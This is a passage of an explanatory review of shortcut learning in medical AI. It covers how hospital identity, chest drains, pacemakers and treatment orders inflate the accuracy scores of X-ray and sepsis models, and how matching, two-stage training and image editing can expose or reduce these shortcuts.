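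The effect on a screening programme would be large. For each test set, Zech and colleagues chose a cut-off that caught 95% of patients with pneumonia. On the pooled set, the joint model then wrongly flagged 29% of patients without pneumonia. The rate was much higher on each hospital's patients alone, at 55% for Mount Sinai and 77% for both NIH and Indiana.

Pooled scores can even put models in the wrong order. Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023), in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, a preprint funded by the company Whiterabbit AI, combined mammograms from a hospital in St. Louis, where 0.9% of the screening exams showed cancer, with a British collection in which 31.4% did. Their first model scored 0.945 on the combined test set, although it scored only 0.838 on the American exams and 0.892 on the British ones. They then trained a second model with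 cancers and non-cancers drawn equally from the two sources, and a third that also left out exams of women with a suspected problem:

| Model | Combined | American exams | British exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.945 | 0.838 | 0.892 |
| Sources balanced | 0.920 | 0.861 | 0.918 |
| Sources balanced, screening exams only | 0.905 | 0.882 | 0.919 |

From top to bottom, the models score higher in both countries but lower on the combined set. A developer who chose by the combined score would pick the model with the lowest score in each country. The American test set has only 102 cancers, so the gains there are uncertain.

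Developers can calculate how much the source alone would contribute before they train anything. Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*, give a formula for any number of sources. For two hospitals it reduces to

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{hospital only}}=\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}(s-h)$$

where $s$ and $h$ are the shares of the sick and of the healthy who come from the hospital with the higher prevalence. For Mount Sinai, these are 0.92 and 0.20, which gives 0.86. Polak and colleagues warn against subtracting this number from a model's AUC to find out how much of the score is real. A high value shows that a shortcut is available, and how far a model uses it is a separate question.

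Polak and colleagues examined that question using recordings of 590 speakers from five depression datasets. One set of models scored 0.206 higher in pooled tests than on datasets they had not trained on. When the researchers removed speakers until depression was about equally common in every dataset, the gap shrank to 0.023. When they removed the same number of speakers without changing the prevalences, the gap was 0.209, so the smaller sample did not explain the drop.

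The simplest remedy changes only how the model is tested. *Developing Biomarker Combinations in Multicenter Studies via Direct Maximization and Penalization* (2019) recommends calculating the AUC within each centre and then summarising the results. For the joint pneumonia model, any weighted average of the two hospitals' AUCs lies between 0.733 and 0.805.

### What gave the hospital away

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 test images from NIH (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.6%). In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained a network that distinguished NIH's dataset and three more recent public ones with near-perfect accuracy.

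Laterality markers, the metal letters that mark left and right, were among the strongest clues because each hospital has its own style of marker. But covering them would probably not have hidden the hospital. Zech and colleagues divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions and calculated how strongly each region indicated NIH. On average, 36 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty, and no image had fewer than 21 such regions. This kind of network mixes in information from neighbouring parts of the image, so a marker can affect more than the region it sits in, but a marker in one corner probably could not account for 36 regions. The researchers suspect that the network also picked up subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images.

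Departments were even easier to recognise than hospitals. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient bedside X-rays from those taken in the emergency department, with no mistakes on 6,254 test images. Zech and colleagues looked through the images and found that it could do this because the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with inverted greys and distinctive text. Hospital B's images in the worked example have the same inversion. At Mount Sinai, the pneumonia rate was lower in the emergency department, whose images were inverted, than on the inpatient wards (32.8% against 41.1%).

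A model trained only on Mount Sinai's images can use the greyscale to estimate which department a patient is in, and doing so will raise its score on an internal test. Zech and colleagues did not measure how much this contributed to the Mount Sinai model's score of 0.802. It was probably not much, because the difference in prevalence was so small and so few patients came from the emergency department.

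A network can be trained to identify the hospital from an X-ray, which shows that the image contains this information but not that a pneumonia model uses it. The blog post *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* offers some direct but anecdotal evidence that one does. The pneumonia model gave an NIH patient a 5% probability of disease, higher than for 97% of the patients in the dataset. The estimate was reasonable, but the model missed the finding itself, a suspicious area in the lower right lung. On the heatmap, parts of that area lowered the estimate, and the bottom edge of the image raised it most, perhaps because framing differs between scanners.

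A newer type of network, the vision transformer, also picks up marks in the corners of NIH's images. It cuts an image into small squares and has many "attention heads", each of which calculates how much weight to give each square. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) reports that one of the 144 heads in a widely used model stood out because it concentrated on single squares far from the centre. In 158 of 200 NIH images (79%), this head gave the top-left corner, where text often appears, more than twice as much weight as the middle. Two other transformers had similar heads, but the researchers tested those models only on 200 images from a COVID-19 collection.

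The sample is small, and the result is weak evidence about diagnosis. The model had trained only on everyday photographs, so its head can't have learned to associate a corner label with a disease. It seems to respond to sharp local contrast, which printed text has. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched off the same head in a model trained to diagnose chest X-rays, the predicted diagnosis changed for 4.9% of the images with strong corner attention and for 5.2% of the others. They conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information, but the result is equally consistent with a diagnostic model that hardly uses the text.

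### Changing only the prevalence

The strongest part of the 2018 study is an experiment in which Zech and colleagues varied the training set and kept the learning algorithm the same. They put together five sets of 20,000 patients each, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and it was equally common in men and women. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed. In the balanced set, 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia. In the most extreme sets, the rate was 9.9% at one hospital and 0.1% at the other.

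The researchers trained a model on each set and tested it on new patients with the same split, then on the Indiana images. The "hospital alone" column is calculated from the formula above.

| Training set | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Internal AUC | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai severe | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| Mount Sinai mild | 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
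| Balanced | 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| NIH mild | 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| NIH severe | 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

In the balanced set, which is the control, the hospital does not help predict the diagnosis, and the internal and external scores are almost the same. When pneumonia is more common at one hospital, the internal score rises, and it rises further when the imbalance is more severe. This happens whichever hospital has more pneumonia, so it cannot be due to a peculiarity of Mount Sinai's sick patients. With ordinary training, the model learned to use the hospital signal whenever it helped predict the diagnosis.

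The internal scores are higher when the extra pneumonia is at Mount Sinai, even though the hospital alone predicts pneumonia equally well in either case. Zech and colleagues don't explain this. One possibility is that Mount Sinai's patients look sicker in general, so a model would tend to rate them as more likely to have pneumonia anyway. That tendency would help when they do have more pneumonia and would have to be corrected in training when they don't. The pooled scores of the single-hospital models fit this explanation.

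The evidence of harm at Indiana is weaker. All four imbalanced models scored below the balanced one there, and in each direction the severe imbalance did worse than the mild one, as expected if the shortcut does harm. But all five scores depend on the same 39 pneumonia patients, and the confidence intervals for the balanced model (0.645 to 0.819) and the Mount Sinai severe model (0.552 to 0.730) overlap. The study's significant P values come from comparing each model's internal score with its own score at Indiana, so a rise in the internal score alone can produce them. An internal score of 0.899 would also have differed significantly from the balanced model's 0.732 at Indiana.

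The study's preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), also gives false alarm rates for these models. At a cut-off that catches 38 of Indiana's 39 sick patients, the balanced model raised a false alarm for 95% of healthy patients and the Mount Sinai severe model for 90%, the reverse of the ranking expected from their AUCs. A cut-off like this depends on one or two patients who are hard to diagnose, so neither figure is very reliable.

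It is also unclear how the shortcut would lower the AUC at Indiana, since shifting every patient's score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged. Either some of Indiana's images resemble Mount Sinai's more than others do, or the imbalanced models learned less about lungs because they could partly predict pneumonia from the hospital. AUCs within each hospital could have helped distinguish these explanations, but the study reports none for the five sets.

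### Labels and patients

Zech and colleagues give two reasons why pneumonia was so much more common at Mount Sinai. First, most of its images were bedside X-rays of inpatients, whereas all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. NIH does not report its mix of inpatients and outpatients, though its low prevalence of pneumonia suggests many outpatients. Second, the labeling methods differed. At Mount Sinai, software marked an image as positive even if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. NIH's software was stricter, and at Indiana people read the reports and assigned the labels.

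Either difference can lower a model's score even if the model uses no shortcut, so the study cannot show how much of the drops between NIH and Mount Sinai came from shortcuts.

The pooled result doesn't depend on why the prevalences differ, because a model can score better by recognising Mount Sinai whether patients there are sicker or reports there are more readily labelled as pneumonia. If labelling is the reason, the shortcut has even less to do with disease, because the model is partly predicting how a hospital's reports became labels. Neither difference affects the tests of hospital and ward recognition, which don't involve diagnoses.

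The experiment with five training sets only partly rules out other explanations, because changing the prevalences also changes which hospitals the sick patients come from. In the Mount Sinai severe set, 99% of the positive cases come from Mount Sinai, with its generous labels and bedside images. Training on these cases may prepare a model poorly for Indiana's outpatients, which could lower the Indiana score without any shortcut. In the NIH severe set, however, 99% of the positive cases have NIH's stricter labels, and the Indiana score was still lower than with the balanced set. Generous labelling therefore can't explain both results, although with 39 cases chance might explain either. A cleaner test would fix the number of sick patients from each hospital, vary only the healthy ones, and use a larger external test set than Indiana's.

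## Hip and knee X-rays: matching patients to find out what a model uses

Zech and colleagues changed the training set to see what a model would learn. Researchers can also keep the same model and change the test patients. In a *matched* test set, they pair each sick patient with a healthy one of the same sex and about the same age, X-rayed on the same scanner in the same department. The model can't use these matched traits to tell the sick from the healthy, so any remaining accuracy must come from something else, ideally the disease. The balanced test set in the worked example is the simplest case, matched for a single mark.

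### Hip fractures at Mount Sinai

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues collected 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients at Mount Sinai for *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019). About 3% showed a fracture, according to software that read the radiologists' notes. They trained their models on 17,587 X-rays and tested them on 5,970 from other patients, 207 of which showed a fracture.

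They also had five facts about each patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and any recent fall) and 14 about how the hospital handled the X-ray, such as the scanner, the department, the technician, the date and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. Models trained on the X-rays alone predicted all 19 better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for telling apart the two most common scanners, 0.98 for the manufacturer and 0.79 for a priority order. The models detected hip fractures about as well as priority orders, with an AUC of 0.78.

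Of these 19 facts, 15 were significantly associated with fracture. A model that used only the hospital variables predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the film did not improve its performance.

To find out what the film-only model was using, Badgeley and colleagues kept the 207 fracture films and chose a similar film without a fracture for each. They repeated this with longer and longer lists of variables to match:

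| Test set | Films | Scanners | Fracture AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,970 | 11 | 0.78 |
| Healthy films chosen at random | 416 | 10 | 0.77 |
| Matched for age and sex | 405 | 9 | 0.76 |
| Matched for all patient variables | 416 | 8 | 0.67 |
| Matched for patient and hospital variables | 411 | 6 | 0.52 |

The second row is a control showing that shrinking the test set did not by itself lower the AUC. Matching only for age and sex, as some studies do, would not have revealed the problem.

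The table does not cleanly separate the effects of patient and hospital variables. Matching for patient variables also made fractures equally common on the two busiest scanners, probably because staff send patients with different symptoms to different machines. So some of the drop from 0.76 to 0.67 may be due to the scanner.

### What an AUC of 0.52 shows

The last figure is indistinguishable from chance (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). Badgeley and colleagues conclude that the model predicted fractures indirectly, through the variables they had matched. That seems right, but they matched many variables at once, so the result cannot show which ones mattered.

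The figure may also understate what the model had learned to detect from the bone, because the AUC includes pairs of patients from different scanners, and a model that relies on the scanner will rank many of those pairs wrongly. In the worked example, the model trained at hospital A has an AUC of 0.65 on the balanced set, but 0.80 if we compare only patients whose films have the same mark. Comparing each fracture patient only with similar controls would have been a fairer test of whether the model had learned anything about fractures.

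This model had little chance of detecting hip fractures, so the result doesn't show that networks in general can't. The researchers shrank each film to 299 by 299 pixels and passed it through a network trained on everyday photographs. They then reduced the output to ten numbers and fitted a regression to them. The ten numbers captured the largest differences between films, and the scanner was the best predictor of eight of them. A thin fracture line could easily disappear in this process. The training set also had only 572 fracture films. Badgeley and colleagues say they chose a simple method because they wanted to compare many models, not build the best one.

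They then applied the same test to a much better model, built by William Gale and colleagues from emergency patients' X-rays in Adelaide. Its AUC was 0.99 on both a random test set and a fully matched one. Gale's team had about twice as many films, a fracture rate of 12% and more carefully checked labels. Their system also found the hip joint first and cropped the film around it, which kept far more detail. We can't tell from the comparison which of these differences helped, though cropping would at least remove any marks at the edge of the film. The result does show that a model that can detect the fracture can still do well on a matched test set.

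### Counting the same evidence twice

A model that infers the patient's circumstances from the film causes trouble when a radiologist combines its estimate with what she already knows. Suppose 3% of patients have a fracture and a recent fall triples the odds. The log-odds for a patient who has fallen are

$$-3.48 + 1.10 = -2.38,$$

a probability of about 8%. A network might pick up some trace of the fall, such as the emergency department's scanner, and report this 8%. A radiologist who thinks the estimate comes from the bone will then add 1.10 for the fall again, which gives −1.28, or 22%. The film need not contain any sign of a fracture for this to happen.

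Badgeley and colleagues simulated such a radiologist with naive Bayes, a formula that treats every piece of evidence as independent. Combining the film model's estimate with the patient variables this way gave an AUC of 0.84. A model trained on the film and the patient variables together, which could allow for the overlap between them, reached 0.86. With the hospital variables included, the AUCs were 0.90 for naive Bayes and 0.91 for the jointly trained model.

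These losses are small, and the formula still did better with the film model than without it (0.79 with patient variables alone and 0.87 with patient and hospital variables). But AUC does not measure whether the probabilities are accurate, and a radiologist who counts every fall twice may estimate some patients' risks at more than double the true figure.

Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, measured how much a model adds to what a patient can report. They collected recordings from 67,842 people who had taken a PCR test for COVID-19 and trained models to predict the result from the audio. The best model had an AUC of 0.846 on a random test set, but only 0.619 on a set matched for age, sex, symptoms and how people had joined the study.

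The researchers also built a test set that resembled the general population. In the version where 20% of the uninfected had symptoms, the audio model scored 0.733, and a simple model using reported symptoms and personal details scored 0.757. Combining the two raised the score to 0.787, so the recordings added some information, but a questionnaire could already provide much of what the audio model detected.

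### Beer, refried beans and knees

Matching removes shortcuts to test whether a model can still detect the disease. Researchers at Dartmouth Health, a hospital system in New Hampshire, instead asked networks to predict whether people drank beer or ate refried beans. A knee X-ray can't show either, so any success had to come from an indirect clue. According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, the researchers used more than 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a research collection funded by the National Institutes of Health.

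Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes the study's results as "highly accurate". That overstates an AUC of 0.63, though even 0.63 is well above the 0.5 expected if knee X-rays contained no information about eating beans. The study also produced heatmaps of the areas behind the networks' predictions, and *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* calls these heatmaps spurious. A heatmap that highlights part of the joint evidently does not prove that the joint contains information about what the patient eats or drinks.

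The X-rays also contained information about where and when they were taken. In an earlier study of the same collection, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained a network that identified the clinical centre with over 95% accuracy. They also found that patients and their outcomes differed significantly between centres. The later study found differences between X-ray machines too, and its networks could predict the year an X-ray was taken.

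The researchers acknowledge that the networks may not have used these variables to predict diet. By the formula for the AUC from the hospital alone, a single yes-or-no clue could explain the AUC of 0.73 for beer only if it were 46 percentage points more common in one group than in the other, for example present in 73% of the people who avoid beer and 27% of those who drink it. It seems more likely that the networks used several weaker clues. Some may be in the knee itself, since men tend to drink more beer than women and have larger bones.

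The team tried to remove some of the clues, including the machine's manufacturer and the site, but the networks still learned others. Dartmouth Health calls these attempts only marginally successful. Brandon Hill, one of the researchers, said that a network prevented from learning one clue "will instead learn another it previously ignored." One would expect this if the clues overlap, as a printed tag and an inverted greyscale do when both come from the same bedside machine.

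Removing one shortcut can leave a model making errors even if the shortcuts are independent. *Peel, Don't Whack* analyses a simplified model that adds up the log-odds of a real sign and several shortcuts. With numbers like those in the worked example, a lung sign might be worth 1.39 and each of three marks 0.85, with sick and healthy patients equally common. If all three marks point to the wrong diagnosis, they total about 2.5 and outweigh a correct lung sign. Removing one mark leaves 1.7, which is still more than 1.39. Removing a second leaves 0.85, so the model makes the right diagnosis.

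Removing a shortcut can even leave some patients worse off. Suppose two marks point to the wrong diagnosis and the third points to the right one. The lung sign and the third mark add up to 2.2, which outweighs the other two marks' 1.7. Without the third mark, the model gets the diagnosis wrong. The paper proves that, in this simplified setting, accuracy in the worst-off group never falls as researchers remove more shortcuts, although it can fall in other groups.

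### Unrecorded variables and discarded patients

Matching has a similar weakness, because researchers can match patients only on what someone has recorded. If the Dartmouth team had matched its patients for centre and machine but had no record of the year, the model could still have used the year as a clue. The largest public collections of medical X-rays lack most of the hospital variables that Badgeley and colleagues used. Even at Mount Sinai, the department was missing for about a third of the films. The researchers treated "missing" as its own category, so an emergency patient and an outpatient could count as a match if nobody had recorded the department for either.

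A model that still scores above chance after matching may therefore be using a clue that nobody recorded. Coppock and colleagues suspected that this explained their AUC of 0.619, and tested the idea on a simpler audio model that scored 0.60 on the matched set. They replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar one from an uninfected person, which should have removed any sound unique to COVID-19. The AUC fell only to 0.55, so the model may have been using something else, such as background noise or an unreported symptom, though they do not consider this conclusive. A hidden clue seems less likely to explain Gale's result. His team had recorded fewer variables than Mount Sinai, but the clue would have to separate fractures from healthy hips almost perfectly to produce an AUC of 0.99.

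Covering part of the image is an alternative that needs no patient records. If a model still works when the diseased area is hidden, it must be using something else. *Mask of Truth* found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays this way, but found no shortcut in models that detect glaucoma from photographs of the eye. The researchers warn that covering the image can't separate a misleading feature from the disease when both are in the same place.

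Matching also discards patients, especially when the sick and the healthy come from different places. *Statistical Design and Analysis for Robust Machine Learning* (Pigoli, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes how people joined the COVID-19 audio study. Among the 37,018 submissions, almost all the infected people came through the national testing service, which mainly tested people with symptoms or known exposure, and almost all the uninfected people came through a random survey. Only 962 uninfected people came from the testing service and 164 infected people from the survey. Matching on recruitment route alone therefore leaves at most 1,126 pairs, before matching on age or symptoms. The matched test set that Coppock and colleagues used had 907 pairs, and its confidence interval was about three times as wide as the random test set's.

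The hip study kept all its fractures but lost over 96% of its healthy films. Its interval widened from 0.74–0.81 to 0.46–0.58, and is probably still too narrow, because the calculation treats each film as independent although the 411 films came from only 186 patients. Better matching can recover a little of what is lost. Badgeley and colleagues picked the closest remaining control for one fracture at a time, so an early choice could use up the best match for a later patient. *Methodologic considerations in the design and analysis of nested case-control studies* found that optimising all the pairs together produced more pairs and closer matches than choosing them one at a time.

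Matching on more variables isn't always better. *Screening for Preterm Birth* left out controls matched for body mass index when searching for early signs of premature birth, partly because controls who are too similar to the patients can hide a real difference. The COVID-19 study matched people for coughs, which the disease causes, so its matched score excludes a real effect of the infection. Coppock and colleagues did this on purpose, because people already know without software that they have a cough.

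## Chest drains, pacemakers and other signs of treatment that every hospital shares

Some clues in a patient's data come from how doctors treat the illness. When air leaks into the space around a lung, the lung collapses, and doctors often push a tube through the chest wall to let the air out. The tube, called a chest drain, appears on every later X-ray until someone removes it. Drains are therefore more common in past X-rays labelled "pneumothorax", the medical term for a collapsed lung, than in others, and a model can learn to predict the label from the tube.

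Each hospital has its own laterality markers, but chest drains look much the same everywhere, and doctors everywhere use them for the same reason. The correlation therefore also appears in external test data, as it did in the worked example when both bedside machines printed the same tag. It breaks down earlier in a patient's care, before a doctor has recognised the collapsed lung and inserted a drain, which is when a warning from a model would be most useful. The disease leads to the drain only through a doctor's diagnosis, so the correlation still counts as spurious.

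### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist in Adelaide, reviewed the NIH images and found, among other faults, positive labels on films taken after treatment. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites his review as a reason for caution about the share of cases a model appears to find in these data. After treatment, a collapsed lung may have expanded again, so a model that finds nothing wrong can be right about the lung and still count as missing a case.

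In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined Zech's public rebuild of CheXNet. Oakden-Rayner reviewed its false alarms and missed cases, noticed that many of the missed collapsed lungs had no drain, and then labelled the test cases by whether they had one. The model's AUC for collapsed lung was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Drains were present in 80% of the cases, so the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. Detecting the other 20% matters more, because an untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless.

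These figures also show why an external test would not help. If a share $d$ of the collapsed lungs at a hospital have drains, and the model ranks both kinds against the same films without a collapsed lung, its AUC there is

$$\text{AUC}=0.94\,d+0.77\,(1-d)$$

The formula gives an AUC of 0.91 at any hospital where 80% of cases have chest drains, and 0.79 in an emergency department where only 10% have one so far. These figures are rough, because the paper reports 0.87 where the formula gives 0.91. The three published AUCs probably don't all use the same comparison films.

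The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 does not prove that the model uses the tube. Doctors often leave a small collapse to heal by itself, so the cases without drains may be harder to see. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also expected the labels to be more accurate for the cases with drains. A model can do worse on a subgroup without using any shortcut, as they found with Gale's hip fracture model from Adelaide, which detected 98% of fractures overall but only 90% of the subtle ones.

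In another of their experiments, an algorithm sorted the collapsed-lung films into clusters by the network's internal features, with no information about drains. Drains appeared in 17% of the films in the cluster with the high error rate and 84% of those in the cluster with the low error rate. The network evidently represents something closely tied to the drain. But on a collection of bone X-rays, the same method failed to separate films with metal implants from the rest. Implants appeared in 29% of the films in one cluster and 26% in the other.

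Unlike matching, clustering doesn't depend on what someone has recorded. But *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training pushes networks to discard irrelevant variation, so the clusters may miss it. This matters less for shortcuts, because a network can't use a chest drain as a shortcut if it has discarded the information about the drain.

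Reliance on drains can also look like bias against one sex. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined collapsed-lung models on NIH and CheXpert, two collections in which drains are more common in one sex than the other. On CheXpert test patients with the natural mix of drains, performance differed significantly between men and women (p < 0.001). When the researchers balanced the test patients by drain, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1). They conclude that the drain shortcut causes a large part of the gap. A nonsignificant result is weak evidence that the gap disappeared. Even so, an audit that recorded only sex would have missed the role of drains.

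The NIH figures come from a 2017 network design and don't show how much a newer model relies on drains. Even with better labels, a model can still use drains as a shortcut. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* repeated its main experiment on a collection in which a radiologist had outlined every collapsed lung. The outlines confirm that the collapse is visible, but any drain is still in the image.

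### Pacemakers and two-stage training

A pacemaker shows that doctors already knew about a heart problem, often long before the X-ray. Jabbour and colleagues use pacemakers to illustrate how ordinary care could skew a dataset, so that heart failure is far more common among patients who have one. They studied 1,296 patients at a Michigan hospital who had developed acute respiratory failure, meaning their lungs could no longer supply enough oxygen. They used a neural network to predict whether heart failure was a cause.

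Making pacemakers coincide perfectly with heart failure in the training data did no measurable harm, even though a network could recognise a pacemaker with an AUC of 0.97. But the skewed training set contained only about 40 patients with heart failure, and the test set only 111 patients in all, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

The researchers then tried to prevent shortcuts by training in two stages. They treat the network as two parts:

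$$\hat{y}=f\big(e(x;\theta);\,w\big)$$

The encoder $e$, which contains almost all of the network's adjustable numbers $\theta$, turns the X-ray $x$ into 1,024 features. The last layer $f$ combines these features into a probability using its own weights $w$. In the first stage, the whole network learns to recognise pneumonia from data in which the suspect attribute is not correlated with pneumonia. In the second, the researchers freeze the encoder and train only the last layer on the skewed heart failure data. The first stage does not push the encoder to develop features for pacemakers, and the last layer can only reweight the features it receives.

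The table gives the AUC for heart failure after training on data skewed by each attribute. The model in the first row started from a network trained on everyday photographs. Those in the other rows had additional training on CheXpert and a second large public collection, MIMIC-CXR.

| Training | Age | Sex | Body mass index | Pacemaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, no earlier X-ray training | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
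| Whole network, after public X-rays | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Last layer only, after public X-rays | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Last layer only, after public X-rays and pneumonia | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

The pacemaker column has the largest rise, from 0.55 to 0.86, but most of it comes between the first two rows. The network in the second row had been trained on many more chest X-rays, but nothing prevented it from learning the shortcut, because the whole network could still adapt to the skewed data. Freezing the encoder then added only 0.01, and the pneumonia stage 0.04, both well within the margin of error. For body mass index, freezing the encoder brought the largest gain, from 0.61 to 0.74, which is better evidence that the method blocks a shortcut.

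Two-stage training did not remove the shortcuts completely. In the test set, sex was unrelated to heart failure, so a model that did not use sex should have given men and women similar scores. After ordinary training on the data skewed by sex, the heart failure score predicted a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.92. After two-stage training, the AUC was still 0.84. Pacemakers were too rare for the same calculation.

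The blur experiment gives a cleaner comparison because the patients stay the same and only the filter changes. Without a correlation between blur and diagnosis, the AUC was 0.82. With a perfect correlation, two-stage training scored 0.82 for the subtlest pair of filters, 0.74 for the middle pair and 0.69 for the most obvious pair. Ordinary training scored 0.62, 0.51 and 0.53, in the same order. Two-stage training did better in all three cases, but it fell furthest below 0.82 with the most obvious pair.

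Jabbour and colleagues also tested pneumonia data that contained the same shortcut, varying the correlation between blur and pneumonia from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2. A weak correlation lowered the score only slightly, but with the two more obvious pairs of filters, a strong one lowered it nearly to that of ordinary training. Signs of treatment could easily cause this problem. Breathing tubes, for example, appear in patients with many serious illnesses, so a hospital may struggle to find a first task where looking for them doesn't also help.

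### Sepsis scores and the orders doctors have already given

Hospital records show treatment as orders. When doctors suspect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, they order blood cultures, measure lactate (high levels may mean that organs are short of oxygen) and start antibiotics, often before the patient meets the formal criteria. A model that uses these orders can appear to predict sepsis when it is only detecting that doctors already suspect it.

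The Epic sepsis model gives each hospital patient a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. Epic developed it on data from three health-care organisations, and its inputs include antibiotics. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the model on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, which had supplied none of the training data. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of these stays (4.9%). For each stay, the researchers took the model's highest score up to a given moment, then repeated the analysis with earlier cutoffs. They counted a score of 6 or more, the hospital's own threshold, as an alarm.

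| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases that set off an alarm | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before that and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The AUC of 0.87 in the first row comes from an external test, but it overstates how well the model predicts sepsis. It includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis, and doctors in Michigan presumably order cultures and antibiotics for the same reasons as doctors at Epic's three organisations. The result in the second row is also too generous, because in 85% of the sepsis cases an order came before the patient met the criteria. In the third row, 5% of alarms were right, about the same as the share of all stays with sepsis, so an alarm gave doctors almost no information.

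Kamran and colleagues also tried each type of order separately as the cut-off. When they counted only scores from before the blood culture order, the AUC was 0.53. When they counted only scores from before the fluid order, it was 0.61, hardly lower than the 0.62 in the second row. Blood cultures may matter more because doctors tend to order them when they strongly suspect sepsis.

Some of the drop occurs because there is less data of any kind early in a stay. The median patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment, and 79 when the criteria were met. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If the lack of data lowers both models' AUC equally, it explains 0.09 of the Epic model's drop of 0.15, and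 the orders may explain the other 0.06.

Using the highest score may have lowered the AUC further. In the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, Lichtner lists this "peak score" method among several ways to evaluate sepsis models, including a single prediction at a fixed time before onset and continuous evaluation. Half of the Michigan patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, enough time for about 15 scores. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours, enough for about 258. The paper isn't entirely clear about whether the researchers used the whole stay for patients without sepsis, but if they did, those patients had many more chances to reach a high score. That would make any model look worse than it is and could explain an AUC below 0.5. The comparison between the two models is therefore more trustworthy than either AUC alone.

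*Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a study in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis, which many models use as their training label. A model that learns to predict this label an hour or two in advance would often warn clinicians after they had already acted.

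### Editing the drain out of the picture

Orders in a hospital record have a time attached, so researchers can discard whatever came after the doctors' first suspicion. An X-ray shows the lung and the drain together. Researchers can compare patients who have drains with patients who don't, but these are different people whose lungs also differ. To keep the patient the same, they can edit the film. They remove the drain from one image or add one to another, and run the model on both versions. The effect of the drain on the model's prediction is

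$$\Delta=g(x_{\text{with drain}})-g(x_{\text{without drain}})$$

where $g$ is the log-odds of a collapsed lung according to the model. If the model uses only the lung, $\Delta$ should be close to zero for every patient. Adding a drain to a healthy person's film is an especially clear test, because the lung gives the model no reason to change its answer.

Editing a drain out of an X-ray can leave traces, such as a smooth patch where the drain was or a faint border around it, and a model may react to these instead of to the missing drain. Editing software trained on hospital X-rays may also have learned that drains and collapsed lungs go together. It may then change the lung when it removes the drain, so the test no longer isolates the drain's effect.

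As a control, researchers can repaint an area of the same size that never contained a drain and measure how much the prediction changes. Suppose a model gives a film a 90% probability of a collapsed lung, and 60% after the drain is edited out. The log-odds fall from 2.20 to 0.41, a drop of 1.79. If repainting an empty area lowers the probability from 90% to 85%, the editing itself accounts for 0.46 of that drop, and the drain for about 1.3. This assumes that both edits leave equally visible traces, so it makes sense to try several editing methods. A radiologist who doesn't know which films are edited can check whether the lung still looks the same.

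A filter applied to the whole film, like the blur in the experiments by Jabbour and colleagues, leaves no patch, but it can't simulate a tube.

### Removing and swapping images for general-purpose models

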